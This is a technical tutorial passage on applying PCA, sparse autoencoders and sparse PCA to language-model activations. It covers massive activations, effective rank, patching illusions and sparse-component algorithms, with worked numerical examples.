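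After picking a site and a layer, a researcher has to choose the input texts and which token positions to sample. *Priors in Time* (Lubana, Rager and colleagues, 2025) estimated the intrinsic dimension of activations in two language models, roughly the number of coordinates needed to describe them locally. It rose steadily with position in the text, so a matrix built from the openings of documents will look simpler than one built from later tokens. The paper also projected each token's activation onto the span of the activations before it, and with 500 tokens of context this projection explained up to 80% of the variance. Neighbouring rows of $X$ therefore share much of the same information, and a few tokens from each of many documents are more informative than the same total number from a handful of long ones.

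Ten million activation vectors are enough to estimate the singular values reliably. In *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) ran an SVD on five separate samples of that size from one layer of Llama-3.1-8B, and the standard deviation of each singular value across samples was under 0.5% of its mean. Individual directions can still vary between samples, because components with nearly equal singular values can rotate into one another.

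### Computing the components

With a moderate number of dimensions, the simplest approach is to stream. For each batch of activations, we add the vectors $x_i$ to one running total and the matrices $x_i x_i^\top$ to another. At the end,

$$C = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i x_i x_i^\top - \mu\mu^\top,$$

and a standard routine returns the eigenvectors. For the 4,096-dimensional residual stream of Llama-3.1-8B, $C$ takes up about 134 megabytes in 64-bit precision. The extra precision is worthwhile because a large mean makes this a subtraction of two large and nearly equal matrices.

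For wider sites, or when only the top few components matter, a randomised SVD takes less compute. We multiply the centred matrix $X_c$ by a random matrix with $d$ rows and slightly more than $k$ columns, where $k$ is the number of components we want. Each column of the product is a random mixture of the columns of $X_c$, and the strong singular directions dominate these mixtures. We then find an orthonormal basis $Q$ for the product and compute an exact SVD of the small matrix $Q^\top X_c$. If the singular values fall slowly, the mixtures include too much of the weak directions. Multiplying the product by $X_c^\top$ and then $X_c$ a few times suppresses them.

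### How many components to keep

$k$ matters little for interpreting individual components, because PCA solutions are nested. Raising $k$ from 10 to 20 adds ten components and leaves the first ten unchanged. But $k$ does matter if we interpret, remove or patch the subspace as a whole.

A common rule is to keep enough components to explain some share of the variance, such as 90%. The share is arbitrary, and a dominant component can meet it alone. Another rule is to plot the singular values and stop at an elbow, where they drop sharply and then level off. A large gap at the cut-off makes the subspace stable, but many spectra decline smoothly and have no elbow.

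Held-out reconstruction error never increases with $k$, because each larger PCA subspace contains the smaller ones, so we can't choose $k$ by minimizing it. We can instead hide some coordinates of each held-out activation and predict them from the rest, since the error of these predictions does rise when $k$ is too large. A simpler check is to compare the variance captured by each new component with that captured by a random direction orthogonal to the first $k$ components, which is on average $1/(d-k)$ of the remaining variance.

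Effective rank summarises the whole spectrum in one number. We turn the singular values into proportions and take the exponential of their entropy:

$$p_j = \frac{\sigma_j}{\sigma_1 + \dots + \sigma_d}, \qquad \text{effective rank} = \exp\Big(-\sum_j p_j \log p_j\Big).$$

The effective rank is $d$ if all the singular values are equal and 1 if only one is nonzero. For singular values of 10, 5, 2 and 1, it is about 3.0, even though the first two directions account for 96% of the sum of squares. Effective rank uses the singular values without squaring them, so weak directions count for more than they do in explained variance.

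We can also measure how many components the model needs. Wang and colleagues replace the activations at one site with their projection onto the top $k$ components, run the rest of the model, and record the next-token loss $L_k$. If $L$ is the normal loss and $L_0$ is the loss with the activations set to zero, the fraction of loss recovered is

$$\frac{L_0 - L_k}{L_0 - L}.$$

This is the most relevant measure if the goal is to preserve behaviour, but a high percentage can make the approximation look better than it is. Zeroing the residual stream makes the model's predictions much worse, so $L_0 - L$ is large. If it were 8 nats (the unit of loss with natural logarithms), a 99% recovery would still leave the loss 0.08 nats above $L$.

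### Massive activations

In many models, the first principal component mostly reflects a few tokens with massive activations, which are extremely large values in a few coordinates. The first token of the text is often one of these tokens. Early MLP layers write the massive activations into the residual stream, and they turn those tokens into attention sinks, which receive a lot of attention almost regardless of the input.

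Very few such tokens are enough to dominate the variance. Suppose 1% of tokens have a value of 1,000 along some direction and the rest have 0. The variance along that direction is $0.01 \times 0.99 \times 1{,}000^2 = 9{,}900$. If each of 768 other directions has a variance of 1, this direction accounts for 93% of the total.

*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) found that the first principal component (PC1) held between 70% and 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers of ten language models. In Pythia-160M, PC1's share was 5% at the embedding, 21% after layer 1 and 93% after layer 3, then dropped to 6% after the final normalisation. In untrained copies of the model it stayed near 4–5% throughout, so the concentration comes from training. In Pythia-1.4B, the score along PC1 had a correlation of over 0.999 with the length of the activation vector, so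 a researcher looking for a topic in the top-scoring tokens would just find the tokens with the longest vectors.

The usual advice is to leave out the first token. Delisle and Tan refitted PCA with different tokens excluded, and the advice worked well for some models and barely at all for others:

| Model | PC1 share, all tokens | Without first token | Also without special tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
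| GPT-2 | 96.7% | 3.9% | 3.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.6% | 2.9% | 2.9% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 95.7% | 91.6% | 91.6% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 99.7% | 99.7% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 76.5% | 66.7% | 14.9% |

Even for Llama, the result depends on the marker that normally opens each text. Without it, PC1 still explains 91% of the variance after we drop the first token, presumably because the massive activations occur elsewhere.

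Filtering by vector length is safer, for example by discarding tokens whose activations are more than ten times as long as the median. Rescaling every activation to unit length has a similar effect. If 1% of the activations point along the massive direction and the rest point in varied directions, that 1% contributes only about 1% of the variance after rescaling. But rescaling also discards any information in the length.

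Dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation also reduces the effect of massive activations, since they sit in a few coordinates. In the residual stream, though, this makes the principal components depend on axes that have no special meaning. Whitening goes further and gives every direction the same variance, so PCA can no longer rank directions by variance.

We can also keep all the tokens and ignore PC1. Subtracting PC1 from the data doesn't change the other components, so we can start reading at the second. I expect refitting without the extreme tokens to give cleaner components, because those tokens may influence several components and because every later component must be orthogonal to PC1.

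### The same problem in sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders minimise the same squared error as PCA, so massive activations distort them as well. Let $w_1$ be PC1's share of the variance, and let $e$ be the fraction of variance that an SAE fails to explain. We can split $e$ into the error along PC1 and the error in everything else:

$$e = w_1 e_1 + (1 - w_1)\,e_{\text{rest}}.$$

SAEs reconstruct PC1 almost perfectly, so the unexplained fraction of its variance, $e_1$, is close to zero. The unexplained fraction of the remaining variance is then $e_{\text{rest}} \approx e/(1 - w_1)$, where $e$ is the unexplained fraction of the total variance and $w_1$ is PC1's share of the total. Delisle and Tan's SAEs for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance outside PC1. The unexplained fraction was about 890 times as high outside PC1 as it was overall.

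Massive activations also affect which latents look important. Delisle and Tan ranked latents by how much the model's loss rose when they set each one to zero, then looked for a matching atom (cosine similarity of at least 0.7) in an SAE trained from a different random seed. In GPT-2, about 47 of the 50 most important latents had no match, compared with about 27 of 50 latents chosen at random.

Their explanation is that an SAE can build PC1 in many ways. These were TopK SAEs, which keep a fixed number of the largest scores for each token (64 here) and set the rest to zero. Their training objective doesn't limit how large the scores are. Suppose the signal is $a v$, where $v$ is the unit vector along PC1. One atom along $v$ with score $a$ reconstructs it exactly. Two atoms tilted 60 degrees to either side of $v$, each with score $a$, also reconstruct it exactly, because their sideways parts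 cancel. Different seeds can tilt the atoms in different directions. Zeroing one of the pair removes half the signal and leaves the other atom's sideways part, of size $0.87a$, uncancelled. The zeroed latent therefore seems essential, even though a different training run would not contain it.

Two experiments support this account. Removing only the sideways parts of the top latents reproduced 88–100% of the damage in four models. Delisle and Tan also added a penalty on the sum of the scores, which is lower for the single aligned atom. This raised the share of top-50 latents with a match from 6% to 95% in GPT-2, with almost no change in reconstruction error.

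Their main remedy, called bypass, is to subtract the PC1 part of each activation, train the SAE on what remains, and add the PC1 part back. In the affected models, the share of the top 50 latents with a match rose from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. The error outside PC1 fell by 34% in Qwen-2.5-7B but by less than 5% in the other models. Even with bypass, only 44–68% of all latents had a match, so it doesn't solve the wider problem of unstable dictionaries. Automated explanation scores for the top latents rose in six of eight models, though only slightly in Gemma-2-9B, and fell in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B.

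### How the spectrum differs by site

Wang and colleagues compared attention outputs, MLP outputs and the residual stream in several model families. Attention outputs had an effective rank of about 60% of the available dimensions, compared with about 90% for the other two. In a middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B, recovering 99% of the loss took 39% of the dimensions for the attention output, 95% for the MLP output and 97% for the residual stream.

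The attention output is a sum over heads, each of which can write to only a small subspace. In a standard transformer, the dimensions of these subspaces add up to $d$, so any overlap leaves some directions unused. Wang and colleagues traced much of the effect to the output projection, the matrix that maps the heads' results into the residual stream. This matrix shrinks some directions much more than others, especially those at the weak end of the spectrum.

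The findings of a residual stream at 90% of full rank and one in which PC1 holds 97% of the variance appear to conflict partly because Wang and colleagues discarded activations with extreme lengths, and partly because the measures differ. If one direction out of 4,096 held 97% of the variance and the others shared the rest equally, the effective rank would still be about 2,760, or 67% of the maximum. A statement that activations are "low-rank" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which measure and tokens were used.

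The ordering of sites has exceptions in which the residual stream has a lower effective rank than the attention output. In Qwen3-8B, the residual stream's effective rank was 3,140 on a broad Chinese dataset but 2,000 on computer code, where the attention output's was 2,410. In Qwen3-4B, the residual stream's effective rank was slightly lower than the attention output's even on broad English text.

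### Starting dictionary atoms in the active subspace

Wang and colleagues found that low rank creates a practical problem for SAEs, because sites with lower effective rank had more dead latents, which never fire. SAEs with 32,768 latents and 64 active per token had 76% dead latents on the attention output of layer 7 in Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 0.06% on the residual stream of the same layer.

A plausible reason is that a randomly chosen atom points partly into directions where the activations hardly vary. Its scores are then too small to make the top 64, so it receives no gradient and never improves. The remedy, active subspace initialisation, starts every atom inside the subspace that the data use:

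1. Centre the activations and compute their top singular vectors, $V_k$. Wang and colleagues used 768 out of 4,096.
2. Draw the dictionary $D$ at random and replace it with $D V_k V_k^\top$, which projects each atom onto the subspace.
3. Set the encoder to the transpose of the dictionary and train as usual.

Training can still move the atoms out of the subspace. On the attention output of layer 15, with 50 latents active per token, this change cut the number of dead latents from about 16,000 to 4 and reduced the reconstruction error by 5%. Projecting onto a random subspace of the same size made things worse, so the choice of directions matters. With a million latents, many still died until Wang and colleagues also switched to an optimiser that updates only the active latents. Together, the two changes reduced the share of dead latents from 87% to under 1%.

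The method gives little benefit on the residual stream. It also fails if training begins with many active latents and gradually reduces that number, because the atoms drift out of the subspace early on. In a blind rating of sampled latents, the new ones were about as coherent as those from ordinary training.

Wang and colleagues call low rank a root cause of dead latents but concede that they have not established the causal mechanism. Low rank doesn't seem to be the whole explanation. With 32 latents active per token, they found that 46% of latents were dead on the residual stream of layer 15 and 0.3% on layer 23, although the two layers had almost identical effective ranks (3,611 and 3,634).

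### Weighting the error by its effect on the output

PCA can rank an important feature low if it is rare, because variance depends on how often a feature occurs. A feature with strength 10 on one token in 10,000 has a variance of only about $0.0001 \times 10^2 = 0.01$, even if it determines the model's answer whenever it appears.

High variance is just as poor a guide to whether a component encodes the text's meaning. Delisle and Tan trained classifiers for sentiment, topic and emotion on Qwen-2.5-7B's activations. Accuracy averaged 86% with or without PC1, and 39%, close to guessing, with PC1 alone. PC1 therefore holds almost none of this information, though it accounts for 99.9% of the variance. The model still needs PC1, since fixing its score at the mean raised the loss from 2.6 to 8.4 nats. In GPT-2, the same change raised the loss from 3.9 to 4.7, but using the mean score for each token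 position instead removed almost all of the increase. GPT-2 seems to need little from PC1 except a large value at the start of the text.

If we want directions that affect the output, we can put that into the error. Suppose a small change $\delta$ in an activation changes the output by roughly $J\delta$, where $J$ is the matrix of derivatives. The squared change is $\delta^\top J^\top J\,\delta$. Averaging $J^\top J$ over tokens gives a $d \times d$ matrix $M$ that measures how sensitive the output is to each direction. (To measure changes in the predicted probabilities, we would put another matrix between $J^\top$ and $J$.) We now look for the matrix $B$ of rank at most $k$ that minimises

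$$\sum_i (x_i - b_i)^\top M\,(x_i - b_i) = \|(X - B)M^{1/2}\|_F^2,$$

where $x_i$ and $b_i$ are the rows of $X$ and $B$.

Let $Y = XM^{1/2}$. If $M$ is invertible, $BM^{1/2}$ can be any matrix of rank at most $k$, so by the Eckart–Young theorem the best choice is the truncated SVD $Y_k$. Undoing the change of coordinates gives

$$B = Y_k M^{-1/2}.$$

This formula exists, unlike one for arbitrary weights on the entries of $X$, because all the rows share one $M$.

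For example, suppose two uncorrelated directions have variances of 100 and 1, and $M$ is diagonal with entries 0.001 and 1. PCA picks the direction with variance 100. After weighting, the variances are 0.1 and 1, so the weighted method picks the other one.

The direction used to read a feature also differs from the one used to write it. If $v$ is a singular vector of $Y$, the score of an activation $x$ is its dot product with $M^{1/2}v$, but the reconstruction multiplies that score by $M^{-1/2}v$.

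MLP neurons affect the rest of the model only through the matrix $W_2$, so we can use $M = W_2^\top W_2$, which gives the exact squared error in the layer's output. In GPT-2 small, $W_2$ maps 3,072 neurons to 768 dimensions and therefore sends at least 2,304 dimensions to zero. Ordinary PCA on the neurons counts the variance in those dimensions, although it has no effect on the layer's output. This $M$ isn't invertible, so we use the pseudoinverse of $M^{1/2}$ in place of $M^{-1/2}$.

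Weighting by effect does not correct for how rarely a feature appears. The rare feature above still contributes only 0.01 times its sensitivity, so it ranks highly only if its effect per unit is far greater than that of common features. Averaging $J^\top J$ over all tokens can also understate a sensitivity that exists only in the contexts where the feature appears. Derivatives also describe small changes better than large ones.

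Researchers can measure sensitivity directly by perturbing activations along a direction and recording the change in next-token probabilities. Interpreting that change requires a sensible baseline. *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* reports that SAE errors had seemed to change the output by an abnormally large amount, but no longer did when compared with an improved baseline for the perturbations.

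### Contrasting inputs

Changing the inputs is often the easiest way to make PCA's components interpretable. In broad text, thousands of features vary at once, and each contributes little to the total variance. A researcher studying one feature can collect inputs that differ mainly in that feature.

Suppose half the inputs have the feature and half don't, and the difference between the two groups' mean activations is $\Delta$. Then

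$$C = C_{\text{within}} + \tfrac{1}{4}\Delta\Delta^\top,$$

where $C_{\text{within}}$ is the average covariance inside each group. The feature that had strength 10 on one token in 10,000 now appears on half the inputs, and its variance rises from 0.01 to 25. Using the same sentence template for every input also shrinks $C_{\text{within}}$. Once $\|\Delta\|^2/4$ is well above the largest variance within the groups, the first component points almost along $\Delta$.

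In the best-known case, *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) recorded the residual stream of Llama models on short true and false statements, such as claims that a city is in a certain country. In plots of the top two principal components, the true and false statements formed clearly separate groups, although PCA had no access to the labels. But the direction separating them could change between datasets, for example when the statements contained a negation.

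The main weakness of narrow inputs is that PCA finds whatever differs between the groups. If the groups are true and false statements, the true ones may also be more familiar or more probable as text. A component therefore needs testing on other datasets before it is given a name like "truth".

With matched pairs, we can also run PCA on the differences between the two activations, which removes whatever the pair shares. If we always subtract the false statement's activation from the true one's, the mean of the differences is the signal we want, and centring deletes it. We should either skip the centring or flip the sign of a random half of the differences.

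### Inspecting and testing a component

To interpret a component, we read the inputs with the highest and lowest scores, since its sign is arbitrary, as well as some from the middle of the range. The extremes alone may reflect only a few unusual documents. We then check whether the component matters by changing it. Ablation replaces its score with the mean, and patching replaces it with the score from another input. If $x_A$ and $x_B$ are activations from two inputs and $v$ is a unit vector, patching from $A$ into $B$ gives

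$$x_B + \big(v^\top x_A - v^\top x_B\big)\,v.$$

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that patching along $v$ can change the output as though the input had the feature of $A$, even if the model doesn't store the feature along $v$. This can happen when $v$ combines a disconnected part, which varies with the feature but has no effect on the output, with a dormant part, which could affect the output but normally stays constant. The difference between the inputs along the disconnected part then causes patching to change the dormant part, which affects the output through a path that the model doesn't normally use.

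They illustrated this with a small network that copies a number $x$ to its output. Its three hidden units hold $(x, 0, x)$, and the output weights are $(0, 2, 1)$. Only the third unit carries $x$ to the output, because the first is disconnected from the output and the second is dormant, staying at 0 for every input. When $x = 1$, patching from an input of 5 along $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ changes the hidden units from $(1, 0, 1)$ to $(3, 2, 1)$. The output becomes $2 \times 2 + 1 = 5$, exactly as if the input had been 5, even though the third unit hasn't changed.

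Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 small. The model reads a sentence that names two people and repeats one of them as the giver of something, such as "Mary and John went shopping, and John gave a drink to", and should predict the other name. Earlier work had shown that some attention heads pass on the position of the repeated name, and that the MLP in layer 8 contributes little. Makelov and colleagues used an optimiser to find a direction in that MLP's neurons that would switch the position when patched. Patching this direction reduced the model's preference for the right name by 47%, but patching all the neurons at once didn't reduce it. When they removed the part of the direction that $W_2$ sends to zero, the effect fell to 13.5%. A direction found the same way in the residual stream reduced the preference by 141%, enough to reverse it on average, and still reduced it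 by 127.5% in the same test.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that good directions also fail the test. In the copying network, the third unit is the direction $(0, 0, 1)$, and most of it lies in the space that the output weights map to zero. Removing that part leaves $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$. By their calculation, patching along the remainder moves the output from 1 to only 1.8 instead of 5, so the faithful direction counts as an illusion too.

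This calculation uses the shortened vector without rescaling it. If we rescale it to unit length, as the patching formula requires, the output is 5 and the faithful direction passes the test. The illusory direction also passes, because the copying network has only one output and both directions therefore reduce to the same vector. The test is more informative for GPT-2's MLP, which has 768 output dimensions.

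Wu and colleagues also argue that activations naturally vary in directions that later layers ignore, so overlap with them is a fact about geometry, not an illusion. They consider the GPT-2 evidence weak because patching the MLP direction changed the predicted name only 4.2% of the time. Makelov and colleagues anticipated this objection, arguing that several components share the task, so one that consistently removes half the preference is significant even if it rarely changes the answer alone.

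Wu and colleagues are right that overlap by itself proves nothing. Patching the whole MLP gives stronger evidence, because it has no such effect. On ordinary inputs, the disconnected and dormant parts don't combine to switch the name, so the 47% shows only what the direction can do when someone intervenes.

PCA on MLP neurons can run into the same problem, because most of a component's variance may lie in dimensions that $W_2$ discards. Before concluding that such a component plays a role, a researcher can compare the effect of patching it with the effect of patching the whole layer, then patch the component again without the part that $W_2$ discards. It also helps to check whether the patched activations stay within their usual range. They did not in the GPT-2 case, where the patch pushed the MLP's output far along a direction in which it normally varies very little.

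## Sparse PCA and components built from few neurons

A principal component usually has a nonzero loading on every neuron, so interpreting a component of an MLP layer in GPT-2 small means making sense of 3,072 weights. Sparse PCA limits each component to a few neurons, but usually explains less variance.

In the template $X \approx SD$, sparse PCA puts zeros in the loadings $D$, so each component involves few neurons, but every token can have a nonzero score on every component. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) instead makes the scores $S$ sparse. Each token then involves few atoms, though an atom can have a nonzero loading on every neuron.

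### Four neurons in two pairs

For a single component, sparse PCA solves

$$\max_v\ v^\top C v \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|v\|_2 = 1,\ \ \|v\|_0 \le r,$$

where $C$ is the covariance matrix, $\|v\|_0$ counts the nonzero entries of $v$, and $r$ is the number of neurons allowed. With $r = d$, the answer is the first principal component.

Take four neurons with unit variance. Neurons 1 and 2 have a covariance of 0.8, as do neurons 3 and 4, and the covariance between the pairs is 0.1:

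$$C = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.8 & 0.1 & 0.1 \\ 0.8 & 1 & 0.1 & 0.1 \\ 0.1 & 0.1 & 1 & 0.8 \\ 0.1 & 0.1 & 0.8 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The first two principal components mix all four neurons. They are $v_1 = (1,1,1,1)/2$, with a variance of 2.0, and $v_2 = (1,1,-1,-1)/2$, with a variance of 1.6. If we allow only two neurons, the best components are

$$a = (1,1,0,0)/\sqrt{2}, \qquad b = (0,0,1,1)/\sqrt{2}.$$

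The sparse components $a$ and $b$ each have a variance of 1.8, while a component with one neuron from each pair has a variance of only 1.1. Since $a = (v_1 + v_2)/\sqrt{2}$ and $b = (v_1 - v_2)/\sqrt{2}$, the sparse components span the same plane as the principal components and reconstruct the activations equally well. However, their scores have a covariance of 0.2, whereas principal component scores are uncorrelated.

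The highest variance a component can reach with one, two, three and four neurons is 1, 1.8, 1.82 and 2.0. The third neuron adds only 0.02, which is a reason to stop at two.

This example is unusually favorable, because sparse components normally leave the principal subspace and lose some variance. We also can't conclude that $a$ and $b$ are the true features, because two uncorrelated features that each drive all four neurons could produce the same $C$. Sparse PCA assumes that features involve few neurons and can't test that assumption.

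### Choosing the neurons is the hard part

Once we know which $r$ neurons to use, we only need to compute the top eigenvector of the $r \times r$ block of $C$ for those neurons. But there are about $2 \times 10^{28}$ ways to choose ten neurons out of 3,072, which is too many to try them all.

The problem is NP-hard, so no efficient algorithm can solve every case unless P = NP. Magdon-Ismail and Boutsidis show this with cliques, which are sets of points in a graph that all connect to one another. Replace $C$ with the graph's adjacency matrix, which has a 1 for each connected pair and zeros elsewhere. For a clique of size $r$, equal loadings of $1/\sqrt{r}$ give $v^\top C v = r - 1$, and no set of $r$ points with a missing connection can reach that value. An algorithm for sparse PCA would therefore also find cliques, a problem already known to be NP-hard. (An adjacency matrix can have negative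 eigenvalues, unlike a covariance matrix, but adding a multiple of the identity fixes this and raises every candidate's value equally.)

The obvious shortcut of running ordinary PCA and setting the small loadings to zero fails in the four-neuron example because every loading in $v_1$ has the same size. We might keep neurons 1 and 3 and get a variance of 1.1.

### Sparse PCA as a regression

The best-known method comes from *Sparse Principal Component Analysis* (Zou, Hastie and Tibshirani, 2006), which treats PCA as a regression problem. In the notation of the linear autoencoder, with $e_j$ for column $j$ of the encoder $E$, it minimises

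$$\|X_c - X_c E D\|_F^2 + \lambda \sum_j \|e_j\|_2^2 + \sum_j \lambda_{1,j} \|e_j\|_1 \quad \text{subject to} \quad DD^\top = I.$$

Here $\|e_j\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries of $e_j$. Statisticians call this combination of squared and absolute penalties the elastic net. The absolute penalty makes some entries exactly zero, and the squared penalty keeps the regression stable when neurons are nearly redundant. The encoder loadings are sparse, so each score depends on few neurons, but the decoder can still use that score to reconstruct all of them.

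The algorithm alternates between the two matrices:

1. Set the rows of $D$ to the first $k$ principal components.
2. Hold $D$ fixed. For each row, regress the tokens' scores along that row on the neurons, with both penalties. The coefficients are $e_j$.
3. Hold $E$ fixed. Compute the SVD $X_c^\top X_c E = P \Lambda Q^\top$ and set $D = QP^\top$.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the loadings settle, then rescale each $e_j$ to unit length.

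When $\lambda$ is very large, step 2 reduces to multiplying row $j$ of $D$ by $X_c^\top X_c$ and moving every entry of the result towards zero by $\lambda_{1,j}/2$, stopping at zero. Small entries become exactly zero, whereas a squared penalty would only scale them down.

Zou and colleagues prove that the method returns the principal components when the absolute penalty is zero. With more than one component, this holds only up to a rotation, as in a linear autoencoder with weight decay. The absolute penalty depends on the rotation, so it also helps determine the axes.

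One test compared sparse PCA with thresholding on ten artificial variables. Four were noisy copies of one hidden factor, four were copies of a second, and two were copies of a third that closely tracked the second. When limited to four variables, the first sparse component used the four copies of the second factor. Thresholding kept two of those and both copies of the third factor, because the third factor's copies had slightly larger loadings (0.401 against 0.395).

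The comparison was less one-sided on real data. For 16,063 genes measured in 144 samples, a sparse component with about 400 genes explained 40% of the variance, compared with 46% for the full first component. Thresholding the full component to the same number of genes explained slightly more variance than the sparse component did. Zhang, Yang and Xue (2022), in *Theoretical Guarantees for Sparse Principal Component Analysis based on the Elastic Net*, point out that the popular algorithm still had no theoretical guarantees 16 years later, and aim to provide them.

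### A convex relaxation

d'Aspremont, El Ghaoui and colleagues, in *A direct formulation for sparse PCA using semidefinite programming*, replace the vector $v$ with the matrix $Z = vv^\top$. The variance $v^\top C v$ becomes $\operatorname{tr}(CZ)$, which is linear in $Z$. If $v$ has unit length and at most $r$ nonzero entries, then $Z$ has a trace of 1, rank one, and entries whose absolute values sum to at most $r$. The relaxation drops the rank condition:

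$$\max_Z\ \operatorname{tr}(CZ) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \operatorname{tr} Z = 1,\ \ \sum_{i,j} |Z_{ij}| \le r,\ \ Z \succeq 0,$$

where $Z \succeq 0$ means that $Z$ is symmetric with no negative eigenvalues. This problem is convex, so an algorithm can't get stuck in a poor local optimum. Every allowed $v$ gives an allowed $Z$, so the optimum is an upper bound on the variance of any $r$-neuron component.

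With four neurons and $r = 2$, we can find the bound by hand. The diagonal of $Z$ sums to 1, which leaves at most 1 for the off-diagonal entries, and no covariance exceeds 0.8. So $\operatorname{tr}(CZ) \le 1.8$. The components $a$ and $b$ reach this value, so they are optimal.

D'Aspremont and colleagues warn that when the solution has a rank above one, its leading eigenvector may be less sparse than the matrix itself. This can happen in the example, where the average of $aa^\top$ and $bb^\top$ also reaches 1.8 but has rank two. Every direction in the plane is then a leading eigenvector, including the dense $v_1$.

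The algorithm's running time grows slightly faster than $d^4$. For 3,072 neurons, $d^4$ is about $9 \times 10^{13}$, before multiplying by a factor that grows with the required accuracy. I would use the relaxation to check a solution on a few hundred preselected neurons rather than to search a whole layer.

### Power iterations with truncation

The power method finds the first principal component by repeatedly multiplying a vector by $C$ and rescaling it to unit length. *Truncated Power Method for Sparse Eigenvalue Problems* (Yuan and Zhang, 2011) adds a step after each multiplication that keeps the $r$ entries with the largest absolute values and sets the others to zero.

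Suppose we allow two neurons and start with neuron 1 alone, at $(1,0,0,0)$. Multiplying by $C$ gives $(1, 0.8, 0.1, 0.1)$, and truncating and rescaling gives $(0.78, 0.62, 0, 0)$. Another round gives $(0.72, 0.70, 0, 0)$, and the vector converges to $a$. Each round on 3,072 neurons takes at most about 9 million multiplications, so this is the most practical of these methods for a full MLP layer.

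The method needs a reasonable starting point. Yuan and Zhang prove that it approximately recovers a sparse leading eigenvector if the starting vector is close enough to it and the sampling error is small compared with the eigengap. Only the error within small blocks of the covariance matrix matters, and it can be much smaller than the error in the whole matrix. The simplest starting point they suggest is the neuron with the greatest variance. A high-variance neuron may be uncorrelated with all the others, so it is worth trying several starts and keeping the best result.

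Journée, Nesterov and colleagues (2008), in *Generalized power method for sparse principal component analysis*, penalise the loadings instead of fixing their number:

$$\max_{\|v\|_2 \le 1}\ \|X_c v\|_2 - \gamma \|v\|_1.$$

They introduce a unit vector $u$ with one entry per token. If $c_i$ is the column of $X_c$ for neuron $i$, the best loadings for a given $u$ satisfy

$$v_i \propto \operatorname{sign}(c_i^\top u)\,\max(|c_i^\top u| - \gamma,\ 0).$$

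Alternating between this formula and setting $u$ to $X_c v$, rescaled to unit length, gives another power method with truncation. A neuron whose column has length $\gamma$ or less always gets a loading of zero, so we can discard it at the start. Journée and colleagues guarantee only convergence to a stationary point, which may not be a local maximum. Their formulation saves the most work when there are far fewer samples than neurons. Activation matrices usually have far more samples than neurons, but we can replace $X_c$ with the $d \times d$ matrix $(X_c^\top X_c)^{1/2}$ without changing the answer.

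To find further components, most of these methods remove the first one from the covariance matrix and run again. D'Aspremont and colleagues subtract $(v^\top C v)\,vv^\top$. This works when $v$ is an eigenvector, but in the four-neuron example, subtracting $1.8\,aa^\top$ leaves a matrix with an eigenvalue of about −0.02, which would be a negative variance. Yuan and Zhang multiply $C$ on both sides by $I - vv^\top$, which can't produce negative variances and, in the example, gives $b$ as the next component.

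### How many neurons a guarantee requires

Magdon-Ismail and Boutsidis measure success by reconstruction error. They look for a sparse encoder $E$ and allow any decoder. Their algorithm selects $r$ neurons whose activations can reconstruct the others well, finds the best rank-$k$ reconstruction from those neurons, and reads off the encoder. For $r > 5k$, the expected error satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|X - XED\|_F^2 \le \left(1 + \frac{5k}{r - 5k}\right) \|X - X_k\|_F^2.$$

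Guaranteeing an error within 10% of PCA's takes 55 neurons for one component and 550 for ten. All ten components can use the same 550 neurons, so a person could hardly interpret each component neuron by neuron. A second algorithm builds the components one at a time and can choose a separate set of neurons for each, but its guarantee is weaker.

Magdon-Ismail and Boutsidis show that for some matrices, $k$ components must use at least $k/\varepsilon$ neurons in total to come within a factor of $1 + \varepsilon$ of PCA's error, so no algorithm can guarantee that error with far fewer neurons in every case. For one component and an error within 10% of PCA's, the bound is ten neurons.

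A bound relative to PCA's error is also weak when that error is large. Suppose the first component explains 4% of the variance, about its share in GPT-2's residual stream when the first token is excluded. PCA's error is then 96% of the total, so a bound 10% higher allows an error of about 106%, which is worse than reconstructing every token as the mean. For one component, the guarantee is not useful until $r$ exceeds 125. Real data may need far fewer neurons, but we would have to measure that.

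### What the components lose

Sparse components are generally correlated and not orthogonal. Journée and colleagues observe that most algorithms don't impose orthogonality, and call enforcing it together with sparsity a hard and "perhaps questionable" task. The lack of orthogonality may not matter much, since there is little reason to expect features to be orthogonal.

Sparse components can be correlated, which complicates explained variance. If we reported a component $a$ with variance 1.8 twice, the two variances would add up to 3.6, but the second copy would explain nothing new. Zou and colleagues correct for this by removing from each component's scores whatever the earlier components predict, then adding up the remaining variance. They tested this on 13 measurements of pit props, the timbers that hold up mine tunnels. Their six sparse components had 18 nonzero loadings instead of 78.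 The variances added up to 80.5% of the total, or 75.8% after the correction, compared with 86.9% for PCA.

The corrected total for $a$ and $b$ is $1.8 + (1.8 - 0.2^2/1.8) \approx 3.58$, which is less than the 3.6 captured by the principal components, even though both pairs span the same plane. In general, the corrected total also depends on the order of the components. The reconstruction error with the best decoder is easier to interpret, and it is 0.4 for both pairs.

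The solutions are also no longer nested. Raising $r$ from two to four replaces $a$ with $v_1$ instead of refining it, and methods that fit all components together may change all of them when $k$ increases.

The choice of neurons can also depend heavily on the method. Magdon-Ismail and Boutsidis ran five algorithms on the pit-prop data with two components and a target of five measurements each. The first component from one of their algorithms had noticeable loadings on three measurements, while the truncated power method's had loadings on five, and only one measurement appeared in both. A researcher who names a component after its neurons should first check that another solver selects the same ones.

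### What they gain when samples are few

Sparsity can make components more accurate as well as easier to interpret. *Sparse Principal Components Analysis* (Johnstone and Lu, 2009) studies data with one true direction plus independent noise of equal variance in every coordinate. As $n$ grows, the first principal component converges to the true direction only if $d/n$ goes to zero. Otherwise, there are so many possible directions that the estimate always picks up some of the noise.

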